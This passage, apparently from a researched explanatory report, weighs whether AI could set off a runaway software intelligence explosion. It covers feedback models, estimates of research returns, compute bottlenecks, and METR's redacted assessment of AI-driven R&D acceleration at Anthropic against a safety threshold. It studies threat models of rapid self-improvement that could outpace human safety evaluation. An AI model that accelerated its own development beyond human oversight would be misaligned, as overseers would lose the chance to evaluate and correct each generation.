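4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

In the version of Solomonoff's model with a floor, the second phase lasts until year 3.75, when the third begins. There is no fourth phase because the model has no ceiling. Ord presents the sequence of phases as plausible, not as a forecast, and it depends on each round improving capability by a roughly constant percentage.

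People who expect an explosion could accept most of this. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes that the explosion will eventually fizzle out. It gives about a 60% chance that the explosion will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. A minimum generation time of a few days would rule out a singularity but barely change that forecast. If the minimum were several months, that much compression would be harder to achieve.

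### Why early measurements can't settle the question

The curves in the first table differ little after six months, with *A* at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78. Better measurements would help tell them apart, but Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can show for certain whether a process will explode. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the feedback at every level of capability, including levels no system has reached.

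Suppose the exponent is 1.5 until *A* reaches 16 and then drops to 0.5. For the first eighteen months, *A* grows exactly as it would if the exponent stayed at 1.5, which would produce a singularity at year 2. Instead, *A* is 64 at year 2. Weak feedback can also become strong once AI can do the last few tasks that needed people.

Near the threshold, a small change in *β* can also determine whether the percentage growth rate rises or falls. With *λ* = 0.6, a *β* of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1.1, and a *β* of 0.7 gives 0.9. After one doubling of efficiency, the percentage growth rate has risen by 7% in the first case and fallen by 7% in the second. Current measures of AI progress are much too noisy to detect that difference. After ten doublings, the growth rate has doubled in the first case and halved in the second, but by then efficiency is a thousand times higher.

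Ord still counts an exponent above 1, measured over some range, as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against it. He would also consider how the exponent has been changing and how far generation times could fall. He suggests that regulators might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

### Dangerous speed without a singularity

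Ord warns against taking comfort from this. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the shape of the growth curve would not change, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would shrink to about 40 days. During a three-month safety evaluation, developers would make what used to be two and a half years of progress. People would have little chance to learn from the problems of one generation of systems before the next arrived.

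A large speed-up is possible even when *r* is below 1. Forethought argues that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. Suppose people have been doubling algorithmic efficiency every year, and automation multiplies the research workforce by 100. With *λ* = 0.6, the pace of progress immediately rises about 16-fold. With *β* = 0.75, *r* is 0.8, so the growth rate falls from then on.

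But the growth rate falls slowly. Efficiency rises a hundredfold before the rate halves, and this takes about seven months, compared with more than six and a half years at the old pace. The result assumes that the AIs doing the research are as good as the people they replace and never wait for computing power to run their experiments.

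## Are diminishing returns and bottlenecks strong enough to stop runaway growth?

Every model of feedback depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Most sceptics think this happens too quickly for growth to run away. Several research groups have tried to measure the rate, and their estimates for software fall on both sides of the threshold for runaway growth.

### Endless improvement with a ceiling

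Walsh uses the kind of diminishing returns that Chalmers described to argue against a singularity. He writes that if each gain is half the size of the one before, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. This holds only if the first gain is no more than half the starting level. A system that starts at 1 approaches 2 if its first gain is 0.5, but approaches 3 if its first gain is 1.

The ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that gains shrink by a fixed proportion, and its height depends on that proportion. If the first gain is 0.1 and each later gain is 1% smaller than the last, the system approaches 11 times its starting level. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, there is no ceiling. Walsh's evidence is that AI systems tend to improve quickly at first and then get stuck. This fairly describes one method applied to one task, but researchers have often made further progress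 by changing the method, as the ImageNet entrants did in 2012.

Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have a natural limit, and he sees no reason why it must be far above the human level. Forethought replies that humans are probably the first animals intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent that could exist. It also expects developers to train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood, which would leave a lot of room to make training more efficient. This comparison relies on rough estimates of how much the brain computes.

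Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity, the theory of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a puzzle with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that such results mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases. He argues that an AI system can settle for a good approximation or find a way around the problem, and that even a small advantage over competitors can be worth a lot. Walsh partly anticipates this reply by saying that approximations have limits too. He is surely right that some problems will stay out of reach, but they would prevent an intelligence explosion only if they included finding better ways to train AI, and nobody has shown that they do.

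Yampolskiy had made similar arguments a year before Walsh, and he still leans towards expecting a singularity.

### Linear science on exponential effort

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", in a passage that Walsh quotes. As researchers study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow progress towards understanding cognition. It may well have, but AI developers have since made a great deal of progress without that understanding, by training large networks and testing what they can do.

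*The Singularity is not coming* (2012), by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues more broadly that science advances roughly linearly, even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially. He judges that physics may have progressed slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He explains this with a simulation in which a new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each puts 100 points of effort into whichever remaining discoveries have the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

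Chollet then models an AI system that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up its work, but the impact of successive discoveries shrinks by a fixed factor. The system's total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, its speed stops rising, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. If its computing power grew exponentially, it could make linear progress.

Chollet assumes the same shrinking series as Walsh, so the stagnation follows from his assumption. His simulation gives that assumption little support. He admits that he chose the distributions of impact and effort without any data, and even in his own results, impact does not fall by a fixed factor. It drops by 61% from the first researcher to the second, but by only 21% from the second to the third. He also concedes that progress could be exponential at the start if enough big discoveries remain. This is a large concession, because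 that early period could include everything people fear from an intelligence explosion.

A workforce of AI researchers can grow fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, as Forethought illustrates with a toy model. In the model, every AI researcher writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. In one version, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and in the other, one and a half times as many.

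| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the second version, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The returns to research, *r*, are about 0.6 in the first version and 1.7 in the second.

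Chollet's observation about science is compatible with either version, because "linear" depends on the scale. For example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If each doubling counts as one step, progress was linear while effort grew exponentially. Research effort doubled about four times in that period, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, so *r* was about 5. Forethought cites a similar figure for the graphics chips used in AI, but warns that it may be somewhat too high. The chip industry was thus far above the threshold of 1, even though it is known for falling research productivity. This did not cause runaway growth because people still had to design the chips.

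The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this would require growth to accelerate over a long period, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. His objections are that new ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits constrain growth, and that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller improvements in performance. The last objection has the same weakness as the argument from chess ratings, because the size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. But his demand for evidence is fair, because Good and Chalmers did not estimate how quickly the returns to AI research diminish.

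### Losses at every step

*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, is based on experience of training language models. Lambert agrees that AI models are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects so much friction that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One source of friction is that agents can lower a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He remembers that people were excited about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks, during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

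Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that describes how little a whole job may speed up when only part of it gets faster. If agents do 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. He also expects people to keep deciding which projects get expensive computing power, though he thinks this will slow progress only slightly.

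These frictions are realistic, but Lambert does not estimate their size, and a feedback loop can lose a lot to friction at every step and still be above the threshold for runaway growth. Jones's model already includes a penalty for crowding, and growth can still run away in it. The limit from Amdahl's law also rises as agents take over more of the work. If they do 99% of it, the limit is a hundredfold speedup. Lambert's case is strongest if people remain necessary for a substantial share of research. He thinks they will, because he doubts that better optimization will produce the new approaches that AI needs.

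### Estimates of *r*

Returns to research look low for the American economy as a whole. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed data from Bloom and his colleagues. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, while total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grew by 1.41%. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an *r* of about 0.27. Bloom's own method gives 0.32.

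Even this estimate is shaky, because productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical model and could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom measured it, had no effect on productivity. Bloom may have measured the wrong input, since he calculated the number of researchers from the wages of college-educated men and spending on intellectual property.

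Software may be quite different, so they also estimated *r* for five kinds of program. They had the best data for the chess engine Stockfish. They converted its Elo gains into efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. For each of the other four, they had a single average rate of improvement and measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field.

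| Field | Best estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if research has any effect |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization problem) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

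The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. Only the SAT solver interval lies entirely above 1, and its data are especially rough. Erdil and colleagues inferred the speed of progress from a paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from an assumption that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

Stockfish also shows how a simple method can mislead. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the result of the full analysis. This division works only when both quantities have grown at steady rates for a long time, but many estimates for AI still rely on it because the data don't allow anything better.

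Forethought raises the computer-vision estimate of *r*, perhaps by up to two times, because improvements in how developers train a model combine with later improvements in how people use it. It considers another doubling plausible because measures of efficiency miss new capabilities. Its best guess is then about 1 to 4. It lowers this range to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for experiments, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed amount.

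The two ends of this range imply very different rates of growth. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month, and ignore crowding. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the third is complete after seven months and the fourth after fifteen. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and efficiency would pass every finite level within three and a half months. The adjustments that produced the range are mostly judgement. Whether most of the range lies above 1 depends on one of them, the reduction for fixed computing power.

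### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people or AI systems to think of them. If clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments, adding a large number of AI systems as researchers could speed up progress on the existing chips. If not, most of those systems would have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

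Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, and runaway growth depends on whether *r* is above 1. If *σ* is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then run away only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, and in that case human researchers could have caused runaway growth without AI.

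The ceiling on effective research effort can still be high. Suppose that computing power and labour matter equally at the start. Unlimited labour can then at most double that effort if *σ* = 0.5, but can multiply it by up to 16 if *σ* = 0.8.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power got much cheaper compared with researchers' wages in those years. If the two inputs can replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher. The basic equation is:

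log(computing power per researcher) = *σ* × log(wage / price of computing power) + constant

This gives a *σ* of 2.58, so researchers and computing power would be good substitutes. But as models get larger, a useful experiment may have to get larger too. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

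A made-up company shows how the same history can support both answers. Its wages stay the same, the price of computing power falls to a tenth, and both the size of its largest model and its computing power per researcher grow 100 times. If the input is computing power, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in use per researcher, so *σ* is 2. If the input is large experiments, each one costs ten times as much, yet the company still runs just as many per researcher. It has not replaced any experiments with labour, so *σ* is 0.

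The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing power went into research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

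The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. The change is some reason to take the second version seriously, despite its worse data.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that one extra ECI point would have to add about 15% to research effort for progress to accelerate by itself. Their September 2026 calibration put the feedback below the threshold.

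The calculation needs two numbers. The first is *r*, estimated at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled every year. The second is the increase in computing power or algorithmic efficiency needed to gain one ECI point, which is about 15%. With an *r* of 1, research effort must also rise by 15% for each point gained to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than 15%, growth speeds up.

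The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the 9% comes from spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points. A 15% gain per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

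Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from the engineers' own impressions and measures only their productivity, while the company's total research effort also depends on computing power. If the true gain was only twofold, the observed figure is about 4%. The survey also accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points and the fourfold gain are not strictly comparable.

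However, an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points added nothing to productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain. Each of the last eight would have added about 19%, more than the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold itself depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. They list several estimates besides the threefold one they use. This is what happens to the threshold if research effort still triples every year:

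| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest estimate, which covers all stages of making a model and not just the first, would put the threshold below the observed 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing fivefold a year and efficiency only threefold, *r* is about 0.7 and the threshold is about 23%. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, and it does not reliably show how far away that point was.

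### Which bottlenecks have evidence behind them?

A METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe provides direct evidence that agents run out of easy improvements. It compared people and agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This fits Lambert's doubts about adding more agents, although the agents' results come from one run on one program that was already well optimized.

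Evidence also suggests that progress in algorithms has depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some new methods therefore help mainly when developers have a lot of computing power. In the most extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until developers bought more chips.

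Nobody knows whether this would still hold if computing power stopped growing. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies wanted large models. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for methods that suit smaller models, as university laboratories already do. Shortages of chips and power, or local opposition to data centres, could slow the growth of computing power but would not prevent a software explosion on existing chips. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

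The evidence is mixed on whether the need for experiments would be a bottleneck. Companies use most of their research computing power for experiments, so they clearly find them valuable, but that doesn't tell us how well better planning could replace them. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as long as the experiments don't have to grow with the largest models. Forethought also suggests that AI researchers might move to methods that need hardly any experiments, but this is speculation.

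Whether a shortage of data would limit growth is also mostly conjecture. Some researchers argue that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data, while others think better algorithms reduce the amount of data a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no figures on what companies spend on data. They consider better filtering of web text a one-time gain, but think AI systems could help create the practice problems that developers use in later training.

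There is direct but limited evidence that human judgement is a bottleneck. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents abandoned their research questions too early. Poor judgement clearly limited those agents, but whether it will continue to limit agents is a guess. Lambert expects the final limits to be the best researchers' intuition and the time needed for experiments. His example of AutoML supports this only weakly, because AutoML tools searched through settings that people had chosen in advance, while current agents can read papers, propose hypotheses and write the code to test them.

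## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as before October 2025, and AI probably caused most of the speedup. METR saw a great deal of internal data, but outsiders have to take much of its conclusion on trust because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

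### Programmers misjudge how much AI helps them

Asking researchers is the simplest way to measure AI's effect on their work, but their answers can be misleading. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers still believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

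AI tools then improved, and METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI now cut the time per task by 18% among ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% among the 47 new ones (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

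METR considers these results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. If a programmer submits only the half of their tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no speed-up, even if AI halves the time for the other half. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure working time reliably when someone ran several agents at once. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but it can't tell from its data how much larger.

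### Anthropic's figures from inside the company

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* relies partly on counts of code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

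Thomas Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argued that eight times as much code still implies that researchers' total output had more than doubled. He assumed that each line was as useful as before, and got this result from every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. A made-up example shows how much the assumption about usefulness affects the estimate. Suppose that research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code when everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then doubles output. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful amount of code has only quadrupled, and output rises by 59%.

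The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March poll of 130 people in its research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked how Anthropic had worded the question and how long people had spent on their answers. Redwood added that if Anthropic didn't think the survey meant much, it should say so or leave such surveys out.

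In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited an earlier survey of how its staff used its models as evidence that Claude could not yet automate research. METR (2026) had already criticized that survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. Surveys of this kind can therefore mislead in either direction.

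Productivity can also rise a lot on work of limited value. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

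Some of the other evidence comes from measurements rather than people's impressions. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This task again has a fixed, checkable target, and the starting program may have left much more room for improvement than the NanoGPT program on which agents soon got stuck.

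Anthropic's evidence on judgement is harder to interpret. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each one to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to what the researcher did 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Since Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

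In September, Anthropic added an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether the models themselves were improving faster. METR staff investigated this question from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training computation, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but the companies give it free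 access to their models.

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on this index as in the previous two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) puts METR's new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

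The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. But dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller increase in pace still fits quite well. Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, so some of the gain could come from a one-time increase in size.

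Other analyses of the data give quite different answers. The second and third rows below come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's choices of how to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
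| dprkay's fit, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly closer to 1.3 or 3 |

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis but not the choice of method. That is why the range in the second row reaches down to 1.1, or hardly any acceleration. METR's judgement of about 2 also draws on evidence that Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't repeat the reasoning from the table's other rows to the last one. The team did not fully agree on that judgement.

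METR gives several reasons its estimate could be too high. The AECI consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, and models may be improving faster on these than on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

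### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's models came to improve 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, they would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

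Employees told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting researchers and rarely made contributions entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that this would soon change. The assistant role would suit agents like those Kirgis and colleagues tested, which were good at engineering but gave up on their research questions too early.

In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. For example, ten researchers who each finish their code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait for the same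 chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless argues that a figure of about ten is what we should expect if AI has doubled the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more training computation and because they find better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the algorithms have sped up, work on algorithms must be going three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, it must be going 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about METR's result, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
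2. Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, progress grows with the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10.

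She considers this very uncertain. The second step matters most, because squaring a number magnifies any error in it. If labour counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, a threefold speed-up would require only about five times as much labour. If AI also made each experiment cheaper, the researchers would need less of a boost. The rough agreement between her 10 and the staff's 12 therefore only modestly supports either number.

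If METR is right to attribute most of a twofold acceleration to AI assistance, that counts against Whitfill and Wu's most pessimistic estimate, in which additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments. Under that estimate, AI assistance could hardly have had such an effect unless Anthropic's experiments had also become more numerous or more efficient.

METR also saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Continued progress also wouldn't imply runaway growth, because ideas could still become harder to find quickly enough to prevent it.

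### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and which of its conclusions depended on the removed material.

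Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

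Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That is possible, since METR saw it and reached a firmer conclusion than the table alone justifies. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. The redactions are a reason to give METR's judgement less weight than an open study, but we can infer little from them about whether the true figure is higher or lower.

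### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speed-up, so it matters to the company whether the figure is slightly below or above two. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when the automation of research is a plausible cause of the increase.

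In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

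Anthropic's later estimates changed as it added new models. Its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes more of the unreleased models. Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already done so. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the threshold.

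Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, while METR compares it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, as METR considers possible, the ratio of 1.9 would be lower when measured against the policy's baseline. Even with the same baseline, an estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company is above or below 2.

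### Catching up, spending more, or both

Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated, but thinks much of the public record shows a company catching up with its rivals. The estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, partly supports him. A company that starts behind can copy methods that already work for others, and its progress will slow once it catches up. But Anthropic was among the leaders by 2026, so catching up can't easily explain why its unreleased models kept improving quickly in the autumn.

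He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only a faster increase in training computation. Anthropic may have spent more on staff, data or computing power for experiments. It also spent money on running AI agents, and any progress they produced would count as an effect of both spending and AI. Naam acknowledges that the economists' analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

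If Anthropic doubled its pace by spending much more each year, it could stay at that pace only while its budget kept growing. Better models that let it do more research with the same budget would help it develop the next models, and that feedback could lead to runaway growth.

Naam's main evidence against an imminent explosion is that agents inside OpenAI and Google reliably complete only short tasks. This is good evidence that agents can't yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence that they don't speed researchers up, because people can check and correct the agents' work. An agent that fails half the time on a four-hour task can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are quick to spot and the attempts use few resources. Naam also criticizes Anthropic for hiding its evidence while OpenAI publishes success rates month by month, and he is right that outsiders can test OpenAI's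 claims more easily.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

METR's result describes a change from one exponential to a steeper one. An index that rises by 29 points a year instead of 15 still rises in a straight line, and, as with the ECI, a straight line means exponential growth in the odds of success. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the line would keep bending upwards even if Anthropic, which was adding people and chips, stopped doing so.

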